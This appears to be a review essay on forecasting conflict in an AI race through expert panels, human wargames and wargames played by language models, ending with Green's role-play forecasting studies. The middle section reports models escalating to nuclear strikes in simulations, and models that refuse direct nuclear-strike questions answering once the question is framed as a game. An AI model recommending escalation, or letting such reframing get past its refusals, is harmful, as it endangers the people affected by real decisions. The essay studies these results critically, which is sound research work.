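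The European panel's worries also differed from the MIT panel's. When Ojanen and colleagues asked about risks to democratic societies, 55 per cent of the experts were especially concerned about the concentration of power and 46 per cent about disinformation. Several said they worried more about harms in the near and medium term than about threats to human existence. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies asked different questions. But the European panel had come together to discuss regulation, whereas the MIT panel's task was to rate how bad AI could get. A reader of only one study could easily mistake its panel's concerns for those of experts in general.

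### Rating a risk without tracing its path

Suppose a company rushes to finish a powerful model, a rival state steals it, and the victim's government retaliates by attacking a data centre. In the MIT study's list of risks, the rush belongs to competitive dynamics, and the theft could belong to security vulnerabilities or to cyberattacks. The retaliation has no obvious place, and the survey had no question about how a theft would change the chance of retaliation. Panellists mentioned such events in scattered parts of the survey. One raised the incentive to steal a model that had cost a trillion dollars to train in a comment on weapons and cyberattacks. Another mentioned conflict over AI and chips when discussing the loss of a shared sense of reality.

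Experts can agree on a probability and still disagree about what to do. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, who disagree about whether a faster race would be safer, could both estimate a 15 per cent chance that competitive dynamics will lead to catastrophe. A government that read only that estimate would not know whether to slow its companies down or open them to inspection.

For *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2023) used a survey rather than a Delphi panel. They asked experts from the public and private sectors to judge the likelihood and impact of different features of an AI future. Analysts can then combine these features into scenarios. The respondents were less certain about a future with one powerful AI agent than about one with many interacting systems. These scenarios describe the conditions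 under which a crisis might occur, but they don't establish how one government would respond to another's move.

A panel could estimate the risk of escalation by taking the steps of a crisis in order. The organisers might ask how likely a theft is, then how likely the victim is to discover it and, if it does, how likely it is to retaliate. Experts who disagree about the final risk could see which step they disagree about, and cyber security experts would not have to guess how a president would react.

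## Games played by language models

A wargame follows a crisis from one step to the next, but bringing people together to play one is slow and expensive. Some researchers therefore replace the people with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, software that plays a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in under a minute on a consumer graphics card. A small group of people would take twenty minutes or more. Researchers can run such a game hundreds of times, then change one sentence of the instructions and run it again. They also get a full transcript, including the reasons a model writes down before each move, although those reasons may not be what caused the move.

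The practice of replacing wargame players with computers is older than language models. In the 1980s, RAND's Strategy Assessment System could replace a player with a program that followed specialists' rules. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues write in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) that early American attempts to replace players with computer models made play more "rational" and also led to more nuclear use.

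### Player, adviser and adjudicator

Snow Globe can use a model in any of three roles. A model that plays a leader receives an account of the game so far, a short description of its character and a question about what it would do. Models can also advise a human player, for example as members of a team that a person leads. As adjudicator, a model receives everybody's plans and an instruction to combine them into an account of the next month. Hogan and Brennen added "Include unexpected consequences" to this instruction, which led the model to include events that no leader had ordered, such as riots.

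When the adjudication went wrong, the model usually repeated itself or invented plans that the players had never made. Model adjudication still appeals to teachers because human adjudication takes so much class time. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that a few seminars there have used models to speed up adjudication. In research, however, a model that tends to let thefts succeed will have the same tendency in all thousand runs of a game, and the large number of runs will make the result look more reliable than it is.

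### The first studies, in 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models govern eight fictional nations for fourteen simulated days. The same model controlled all eight nations in a game, and the researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Each day, every nation chose up to three actions from a list ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, one of which began without conflict.

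Military capacity rose for all five models in every scenario, even though the list of actions included disarmament. Rivera and colleagues see this as a sign of arms-race dynamics. But capacity would also rise if every nation armed steadily regardless of its rivals. To show a race, the researchers would need to find that nations arm faster after their rivals do.

Their escalation score also weights hostile actions more heavily than peaceful ones, which affects how the results should be read. It gives −2 points to a de-escalatory action, 0 to a neutral one, 4 to posturing, 12 to non-violent escalation, 28 to violence and 60 to a nuclear strike. A nation therefore needs two peaceful actions to cancel out one act of posturing, and thirty to cancel out a nuclear strike. Every model had a positive score after the first turn, but that doesn't mean hostile actions outnumbered friendly ones.

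Lamparth and colleagues gave the same wargame to language models and to 48 teams made up of 214 national security experts. In the scenario, an American carrier group meets a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait in 2026, and the team recommends how to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes casualties among the militia, and the team must plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams of six, with 80 games for each set-up.

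GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, in the sense that the difference was not statistically significant. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This sounds like substantial agreement, but the comparison could miss large differences. For an action that about half the teams choose, the gap that researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly

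2.8 × √(0.25/48 + 0.25/80) ≈ 0.26,

or 26 percentage points. Matching individual actions also turned out to be a poor guide to whether a model could stand in for people in an experiment. The human teams reacted to whether China was trying to escalate, but not to the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern. GPT-3.5, which matched the experts on the most actions, also reacted to the crew's training.

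All three models were also more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. Among human teams that chose de-escalatory actions in the first move, 65 per cent were aggressive in the second, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the models. The simulated team members hardly ever disagreed, even when the instructions told them to. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team did, which is a serious defect in a substitute for human players.

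### Payne's nuclear crises

The models in those studies are now several generations old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that these were not the companies' top-tier models. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

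In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from thirty options described in words. Payne had assigned each option a value that the models did not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | Strategic nuclear threat (850 or above) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
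|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so the 7 per cent for Gemini is a single case. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. The first figure may be somewhat too high because it could include games in which the models only made threats. A threat to launch a strategic strike has a value of 850, which is above the threshold for tactical use even if nobody has fired a weapon.

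The lack of concessions is harder to explain away. Eight of the thirty options involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one game out of six and lost all four of its games against other models. When there was a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six games out of eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be restrained in another. He is right, but the deadline may not be what changed GPT-5.2's behavior. As he acknowledges, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines included a feared first strike and a threat to the regime's survival. GPT-5.2 could have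 been reacting to the prospect of destruction. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would show whether the deadline was the cause, and would be inexpensive with models.

Adjudication also contributed to the worst outcomes. To represent accidents, Payne included a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one, and only that player was told. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and both times the accident rule turned its choice into all-out war. Without that rule, the table would show 0 per cent for GPT-5.2 in the last column.

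### What makes the models escalate

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results when they had models play Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and described their moves freely. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

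League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell whether their results differ from Payne's because of the objectives or because his players had a menu. But the menu can't explain the change within their own series, since the objective was the only change they report between the second version and the third. Separating the effects of the objective and the menu would take four versions of one game, with and without an assigned objective and with and without a menu. Running each version a hundred times would be feasible with models but almost impossible with people.

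Snow Globe provides further evidence about objectives. Hogan and Brennen ran a crisis between two fictional Central Asian countries 20 times for each combination of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were "doves", 4 times when one was a "hawk" and 14 times when both were. They present this as evidence that a simulated leader's personality matters, unlike in the study by Lamparth and colleagues. However, the descriptions were orders more than personalities, since they told hawks to pursue a national goal even if it meant starting a war and doves to avoid war at all costs. Lamparth and colleagues changed the team members' characters but not the President's priorities. The two results are compatible if models follow stated goals closely and mostly ignore descriptions of character.

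Payne's scenarios contained such orders too. Claude justified one of its opening moves by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again and that it had to press its advantage. The briefing also gave one of the two leaders a reputation for unpredictability. Payne calls Gemini "the madman" partly because it described its unpredictability as a tool, but Gemini was playing that leader in some of those passages.

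Designers can also push a model towards restraint. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which took the role of Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The model's instructions included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, stopped Arctic oil exports, protested to the UN Security Council and released staged footage. This split the NATO players, because some wanted to stay assertive and others feared losing the public argument.

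The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found this behaviour coherent but too rational. The model never made a direct nuclear threat and never acted in the disproportionate or provocative way they expected of the Kremlin. Some players also felt that the model kept up the pressure whatever NATO did. These results are disappointing for anyone who hopes a model will supply the live opponent that scripted exercises lack.

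Training text is another possible explanation for why models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggested that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they end, and that models pick up this bias. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, add that governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would therefore learn the threats without the private doubts.

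This explanation is plausible, but Wolfe also attributes the simulated Russia's excessive caution partly to training text, because it leads models towards reasonable, consensus-style answers. If the same cause can produce both recklessness and caution, we can't use it to predict what a model will do in the next game. A proper test would train two copies of a model on different collections of text, one with many more accounts of crises that ended peacefully, and have both play the same game.

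Rivera and colleagues tested both GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training in which human ratings teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 per cent of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear strikes, and it once justified a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 launched none. Later training can therefore suppress much of whatever a model has learned from its original training text. The comparison isn't perfect, because the base model is also worse at following instructions and was given a shorter history of the game.

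The rules also affect how models play. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game in which newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played one-on-one. No losing model launched a missile pre-emptively, even when it had a working silo. A launch that missed would still have ended the game, so holding back may simply have been good play. The evidence so far is strongest for the effects of objectives and rules. Outcomes changed when researchers changed the objective but kept the scenario fixed, and Payne's records show which wars the accident rule caused.

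### Critics and defenders

Panda and Reddie think it is a category error to call games played by language models wargames. In their view, a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure, so a game without people provides data only about language models. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) defines wargames more loosely, as simulations of conflict in which participants' decisions influence future events, which does not obviously exclude models as participants. Whether a model's decisions can stand in for a person's matters more than the name.

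One reason for doubt is that the models write well. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulations, warns that people mistake plausible language for realistic behaviour. For example, the simulated Russia justified its presence near Svalbard with a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a 1974 convention on safety at sea, and the NATO players debated how to respond. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. The model also offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Russia does not export to Poland.

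Small changes in wording are another problem. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tried to reproduce known findings about human behaviour with simulated people. Paraphrasing the instruction that assigned the roles changed the results considerably, while giving the model background material on the expected effect did not significantly improve them. A difference between two versions of a crisis game may therefore come from the wording rather than the factor the researchers meant to study.

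Repeating a game reduces some kinds of error but not this one, and it doesn't help much in generalising from a few models to models as a whole. Suppose the true rate at which models use nuclear weapons in some game varies between models with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure). With three models, the standard error of the average rate cannot fall below 15/√3, or about 9 points, however many games each one plays.

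Defenders reply that games with people have similar faults. League and Dawson note that players' backgrounds and moods vary, that games encourage people to act when real leaders might wait, and that human games rarely have enough runs or proper control groups. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that traditional games are costly and opaque, and that wider access to AI tools would bring more people into foreign policy debates. Payne accepts that his scenarios are artificial but thinks models could become a powerful way to explore crises once researchers know where their reasoning does and doesn't match people's.

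### From models to human leaders

Payne's condition is reasonable, but meeting it requires people and models to play the same game. Lamparth and colleagues did this for one crisis and three experimental factors, with models that are now old. Comparing Payne's 95 per cent with the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is no substitute. Human players used nuclear weapons in most games of SIGNAL but rarely in the International Crisis Wargame, so a high rate could come from the rules of Payne's game as much as from the models that played it. Until people have played his game, his results are weak evidence about what a president would do.

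These games are better evidence about models, whose behavior would matter in a real crisis if officials asked one for advice. But a model may behave differently outside a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several of the nine models tested refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model that refuses an official's direct question might therefore recommend a launch if the official asks for help with a simulation.

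In studies of how people would behave in an AI race, models are probably most useful for preparing the game before people play it. Panda and Reddie recommend using them to draft scenarios and look for inconsistencies. For example, researchers testing whether a guarantee of autonomy stops the runner-up from attacking could first run the game several hundred times with models. If the models kept responding as if the guarantee were a trick because of one careless sentence, the researchers could rewrite that sentence before recruiting anyone.

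## Whether players behave like real decision-makers

Wargame players are probably better substitutes for a president than language models are, but they are still substitutes. How far to trust them depends on whether they resemble the people they portray, whether they feel that anything is at stake, whether the information and pace resemble those of a crisis, and whether the facilitator's rulings are plausible. A game can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a retired ambassador might play a foreign minister convincingly in a game where the facilitator implausibly lets every cyberattack succeed.

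### Who plays whom

Most players of Intelligence Rising came from Europe and the United States, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that many were much more comfortable playing Western actors than the Chinese government or a Chinese company. Players became more confident in their roles over the four years of games, but the facilitators could not tell whether the more confident portrayals were more accurate. American players had trouble switching between US presidents of different parties, so their portrayals of the Chinese leadership deserve even less trust.

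Many of the players already cared about AI risk, which weakens one of the facilitators' more surprising conclusions. The facilitators say they have grown more accepting of China winning the race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. Presumably they were influenced in part by the players, who portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and the companies as less responsible than either government. But someone who cares about AI risk may well order safety research when playing a government that can give its companies orders. That choice reflects how the player would use Beijing's powers and is very weak evidence of Beijing's priorities.

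Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran political games for senior officials at MIT in the late 1950s and the 1960s, was more optimistic. He thought that a knowledgeable foreigner could often work out which options another government would consider, although he warned that Americans tend to assume everyone shares Western ideas of what is rational. But a player must also choose among those options as the other government would, which is harder. In a survey of several hundred officials who took part in the MIT games, respondents called exchanging roles the most useful part. That is a good reason to have Americans play Chinese leaders in training, even if they don't portray them accurately.

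Players' professions also affect how they play. In Intelligence Rising, people with a technical background often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's early Cold War games, reports a sharper split in the 1950s, when the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists showed restraint, even though both groups were working on the same problem. The games may also have differed, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to the players, but it is a reason not to treat experts as interchangeable.

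Few players have held the offices they portray. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, writes that Pentagon wargames seldom involve senior civilian leaders, and that a colonel or an even more junior officer often plays their roles. A colonel may know the military options better than a cabinet secretary, but has probably never had to defend a war to voters or Congress. In an AI race, some of the most important decision-makers are chief executives, who are also hard to recruit as players.

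The best evidence that it matters who plays comes from American Cold War games, many of which had senior officials as players. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used records of 26 political-military games held between 1958 and 1972 to study why leaders refrain from using nuclear weapons. He looked at policymakers because surveys had cast doubt on whether ordinary Americans reject nuclear use, but the public does not make that decision, according to *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a talk he gave on this work. Ludvik (2019), in a review of the study titled *Article Review 120*, reports that the officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s.

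The two sets of games were similar but not identical, so some of the gap could come from the scenarios. If most of it came from the players, games about AI that rely on students and young researchers may exaggerate how readily a government would attack. However, the Cold War officials had spent years thinking about nuclear weapons, and some had handled real crises. Nobody has that kind of experience with AGI, so an official who is cautious about nuclear weapons might not be cautious about sabotaging a rival's data centre.

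### What players have to lose

The lack of real consequences in a wargame is not enough, on its own, to make experienced players reckless, though a common worry is that players escalate because nobody really dies. Pauly's officials knew that the war was imaginary, yet they decided against nuclear attacks. In one game, DETEX, the designers made small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive as they could and minimised the risk of using them. The American players still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. However, the players may have been bolder or more timid than they would have been in office, and nobody can check this by running the same crisis for real.

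Pauly searched the game records for five kinds of argument against nuclear use. Fear of retaliation, which he called deterrence, came up in 12 games. Practicality, meaning that the players saw no military need for nuclear weapons, came up in nine, and concern for reputation in eight. Ethical arguments came up in only three, and the danger of setting a precedent in one.

Ludvik thinks about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of these arguments are open to question. In EPSILON 72, for instance, players said that nuclear weapons had no real role in the limited fighting they faced, and that nobody could promise the conflict would not escalate. Pauly counted this as deterrence, but Ludvik would have counted it as both deterrence and practicality. He would also have counted the DETEX players' argument, which Pauly called ambiguous, as practicality. Those two changes could raise practicality from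 nine games to eleven, almost level with deterrence. The order of the main reasons is therefore uncertain, but ethics would still be far behind.

Ludvik's other objection is harder to answer. Pauly's article and its appendix give only a few words about most of the scenarios, and describe the first as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, when NATO did not intervene, the players' decision not to use nuclear weapons would be unremarkable. That decision would be much more interesting if the players were losing a war in Europe.

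The shortage of ethical arguments is worrying because the players' restraint might not carry over to an AI race. A leader who thinks an attack is wrong will probably refuse in many situations, but fear of retaliation and doubts about usefulness depend on the situation, and a race could remove both. A government might expect its rival to deploy AGI next month and believe that this would end its own independence. Retaliation would then be less frightening because the alternative looks as bad, and an attack that delayed the rival by a year would have an obvious use. The same officials who refused to use nuclear weapons in Pauly's games could therefore decide to attack in this situation without changing how they reason. Many of these attacks would also be cyber operations, which players of Intelligence Rising seemed to think violated fewer norms than military force.

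Officials in the Cold War games may also have risked their standing with colleagues. An officer who demands a nuclear strike in front of superiors might be remembered for it. A student playing among strangers at a conference risks nothing comparable and may even enjoy being the villain. Some of the difference between officials and students could therefore come from who was watching rather than from better judgement. Researchers could test this by having officials submit some moves anonymously.

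Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, two American wargaming specialists, argue that a good wargame makes players care. As World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* summarises their argument, wargames get their power from storytelling, because victory and defeat carry psychological weight, which gives players a stake in the outcome and makes their decisions more realistic. It is easy to believe that players care. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that people who met in person were often more engaged, and tended to invent more creative actions, than those who played online, where e-mail distracted them.

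The second half doesn't follow so easily, because a player's emotions make a decision more realistic only if they resemble those the real decision would produce, such as fear of war. Someone who has spent three hours building up China's AI programme may hate the thought of losing and attack whoever is ahead for that reason. A more absorbing story would then make the player more aggressive, even though a real leader who pictured the deaths more vividly would become less aggressive.

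### Pace, information and the last turn

John McNaughton, who worked at the Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, had taken part a few months earlier in games developed by the economist Thomas Schelling. He remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". This is one man's impression, but very few people have been able to compare such games with a real crisis.

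Cold War crises were unusually well suited to gaming. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post on the history of the method, points out that there were two main adversaries, a control team could invent everyone else's moves, and the danger and short deadlines brought decisions to the highest level, outside normal government processes. A few people around a table can imitate that kind of decision-making reasonably well. An AI race might look similar in its last weeks, if it ends in a confrontation at all. But the years before would involve legislatures, investors and many companies, and McNaughton's remark is no evidence that a game can reproduce those.

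Intelligence Rising covers two years in a turn of about half an hour, so each minute of play stands for about 24 days. In 24 real days, an intelligence agency could recheck a report, an ally could object to a plan and an official who disagreed could leak it. The compression affects negotiators most. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted about two and a half years, or about 38 minutes of play. In that time the players would have to understand the problem, bargain and write the terms while also running their countries. The short turns are part of the reason so many last-minute agreements in Intelligence Rising fail.

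RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises have a more natural pace, because a two-hour session represents a meeting of officials that could take about as long in reality. But the story jumps ahead between meetings, so the players never have to manage the days in between. Older RAND games paused time while the teams wrote their instructions. William Jones, who worked on gaming at RAND for decades, described a procedure in which each team had a set period to write, and the imaginary world stood still until the control team had read both sets of instructions and decided how far to move the date forward. In reality, a rival may act while a cabinet spends six hours arguing.

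Games can also make an attack too easy to order. *Politically Unthinkable*, an article on nuclear strategy, argues that scenarios of nuclear use leave out the political challenges of crossing the nuclear threshold. Games about AI can have the same gap. A team of three players can decide within minutes to bomb a data centre. A president would have to convince advisers and probably allies, and lawyers would ask for the legal grounds for the attack. This process would stop some of the attacks that players order.

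The conditions for winning affect play even more directly. Teams in Intelligence Rising can win by building a large enough lead in military, cyber or soft power, which helps explain why states often try to accumulate them. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes a game designer's difficulty in choosing victory conditions. The designer had tried The Endgame, by D. Scott Phoenix, and wanted to build a fuller version. In that game, about 40 people played AI companies, governments, investors, the public and the AI itself over three rounds. Rewarding whoever controls the most data centres would make little sense if superintelligence might kill everyone. One option was to give each faction its own victory conditions and have everyone else lose if the AI met its own. The other was to have no winner and see what happened. The designer thought the second felt more "scientific" but rejected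 it because the game also had to be satisfying to play.

Most designers probably face this conflict. A designer who lists the conditions under which the United States wins is also assuming what the American government wants. If the list includes being first to AGI, the players will race because their instructions reward it, which is not evidence that a real government would. A game without a winner avoids this problem, but players may then pursue goals of their own, such as making something exciting happen. In The Endgame, the three people who played the public had little to do but complain for two rounds, and then attempted what seems to have been a coup against the American government. They seem to have acted more from boredom than from a judgment about what the real public would do.

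The choice of actors can have a similar effect. The Endgame originally included the European Union, whose players also found little to do. The tested version had only two states, the United States and China, and they went to war early. The designer suspected that having only two states "presupposes conflict between them" and preferred several powers whose alliances could shift. With more powers, a threatened state would have other options before attacking, such as finding an ally, though this would not guarantee peace.

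A last turn that everybody can see coming creates a further incentive to attack. Let *G* be what a team gains from attacking, *L* what it would lose to retaliation on the next turn, and *q* the chance that there is a next turn. If the team cares only about the score, attacking pays when

*G* > *qL*.

Suppose *G* is 10 points and *L* is 30. In the middle of the game, *q* is 1, and an attacker would gain 10 points and lose 30. On the last turn, *q* is 0 and the attacker loses nothing. A rival who expects this also has a reason to attack one turn earlier, so the incentive to attack can extend back through the game. Designers can reduce this risk by making the ending unpredictable. If the facilitator rolls a die after every turn and stops the game on a 1 or a 2, *q* is always two-thirds, the expected loss is 20 points, and holding back remains the better choice.

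The facilitators of Intelligence Rising could easily test this by not telling players which turn is the last. If runners-up then attacked much less often, the rules would be responsible for many of the attacks that worried the facilitators. If they attacked as often as before, the more likely cause would be their fear of what the winner would do. The results from SIGNAL suggest that the last round is unlikely to explain all the attacks.

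### The facilitator as a player

Stephen Downes-Martin, who has taught and studied wargaming at the US Naval War College, argues in an article on adjudication that the people who decide the results of moves become influential players themselves. This is especially true of games about the future, where facilitators have no tested model for predicting what would happen. A facilitator can look up the range of a rifle for an infantry game, but not how well a technology company would protect an AI system that does not exist yet.

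Small differences in facilitators' judgement can add up to a different outcome. In Intelligence Rising, each die has a one-in-three chance of success. If one facilitator thinks stealing a model is hard, they might allow one die per attempt, while another who thinks it is fairly easy might allow three. After three attempts, the leader would have kept its model secret in about 30 per cent of the first facilitator's games, (2/3)³, but in only about 3 per cent of the second's, (8/27)³. Both rulings might seem reasonable at the table, but the two groups would reach opposite conclusions about whether a lead in AI can last.

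Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their facilitators differed in how they resolved actions such as nationalisation and decided whether an advanced AI system was safe. The facilitators were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and recruited new ones through their professional networks. The differences between their rulings are therefore only a lower limit on how much rulings could vary. A Chinese security official or a data-centre engineer might rule very differently.

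Facilitators also influence how much happens in a game. In a 1973 paper on scenario design, RAND's Peter deLeon described how control teams changed the situation when players were too cautious, to give them a reason to act. This makes sense in a training exercise, where an uneventful game would waste the participants' time, but it corrupts the result of a study of escalation because the researchers would be measuring the effect of their own intervention. Too little structure also causes problems. Players in The Endgame had no explicit limits on what they could do in a turn and had to guess what the game master would allow. The designer of the proposed successor hopes to fix this by making factions use up talent, computing power and money when they act.

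Researchers could address this while keeping the facilitator. Cyber security specialists could set the odds of a theft before the game, without knowing who will attempt it. A second facilitator could rule on the same moves separately, and the researchers could report how often the two disagreed. Published studies of AI games rarely include such measures, although they would cost little compared with recruiting the players.

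### Levine against Schelling

In 1964, RAND analysts Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones debated whether such games teach anything, in a series of drafts they circulated within RAND. Levine thought the arguments were still relevant decades later, and RAND published them as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

Levine objected that people who play through one plausible scenario may come to think it probable, because it feels more real than the scenarios they never played. He also thought that the games' "ersatz history" (a situation far removed from current events) and "ersatz people" (players who differ from the leaders they portray) would bias any ideas the games produced. Finally, he worried that many readers would mistake a game's result for a confirmed conclusion about policy if it was worded like one.

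Schelling replied that games can produce things that no analyst can produce alone. He required a game to have at least two separate groups making decisions, neither of which knows everything about the other's plans. Misunderstandings, bluffs and misjudged threats can then arise without anyone scripting them. An analyst who writes both sides of a crisis knows what each side means and cannot be surprised by it. Schelling also compared a strategic idea to a face hidden in a drawing. The artist knows where the face is, so he has to show the drawing to somebody else to learn how hard it is to find. In a 1987 essay, which the blog post *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) discusses, Schelling again argued that however imaginative a person is, he cannot "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him".

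Schelling is right about this, but his argument does not apply to every wargame. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises have one group of decision-makers and follow a script, so they do not meet his definition. They can still test whether players find the hidden face, but they cannot produce a real misunderstanding between Washington and Beijing.

Jones responded to the complaint about ersatz history by arguing that designers could create a plausible crisis three or four years ahead if they started from current news and changed only the equipment. He wrote that the Arab-Israeli conflict and the dispute over Cyprus would probably still be there in 1970, and they were. The designers of Intelligence Rising did something similar when they sped up AI progress, partly so that the world in the game would still look familiar when advanced AI arrived. This approach is riskier for AI because the new equipment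 can change who matters. The game's American companies were Alphabet and Microsoft, but the facilitators admit that small start-ups turned out to be developing many of the most innovative systems.

Levine's first objection also applies well to Intelligence Rising. The facilitators report that the game can change players' beliefs a great deal and makes a radical transformation by AI seem normal to discuss. They present this as a benefit, and it may be one if players had dismissed the idea without thinking. But a player who leaves more worried about war has not necessarily learned anything about its likelihood, because a vivid attack on the last turn may have happened only because of a win condition and a lucky dice roll.

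Robert Rubel of the Naval War College took a position between the two in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006). He thought games could yield real knowledge, but that it depends on the conditions of the game and someone has to judge it before applying it elsewhere. His approach is more useful than asking whether a game was realistic overall, because different findings depend on different conditions. For example, the finding that a thief can turn one AI leader into two at the last moment hardly depends on who was playing, so it is just as useful if a student thought of it first.

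The finding that runners-up attack depends on the players' nationality and experience, what they felt they had to lose, the victory conditions, a predictable last turn and the odds the facilitator set. Pauly's records make it less likely that officials would attack merely because the war is imaginary, but they do not show what those officials would do if waiting looked hopeless. To make the finding credible, researchers would have to rerun the game with officials as players, including some who know China's government at first hand, with an ending the players cannot predict and with odds set by someone other than the facilitator.

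## How games and expert panels have fared against real outcomes

Nobody can check a wargame about an AI war against a real one, but researchers have tested role-play on ordinary disputes that had already ended. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then at Victoria University of Wellington, took descriptions of real conflicts, disguised most of them, and asked different groups of people to predict what the parties had decided.

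### Students in role against game theorists

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a decision by British Steel on whether to buy new plants. Everyone worked from the same description and list of possible decisions. One group, mostly students, read the material and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also wrote to 558 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and 21 sent predictions.

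The role-players were mostly students too. Each read about one character and then about the dispute. They then met the others and negotiated in character, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. In the nurses' dispute, two players represented management, two represented the union and one was a mediator. The group's decision counted as its prediction. If time ran out, the players wrote down the decision they thought the group would have reached.

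On average, the role-play predictions were right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists' 37 per cent and the unaided predictions 28 per cent. Random picks from the list would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, dropped one of the original six conflicts and added three of the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast in their own work, for a total of eight. One of the added conflicts was a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria, in which both countries massed troops on their border because a Syrian dam was holding back the Euphrates. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

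| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| British Steel investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
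| Iraq and Syria, Euphrates water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

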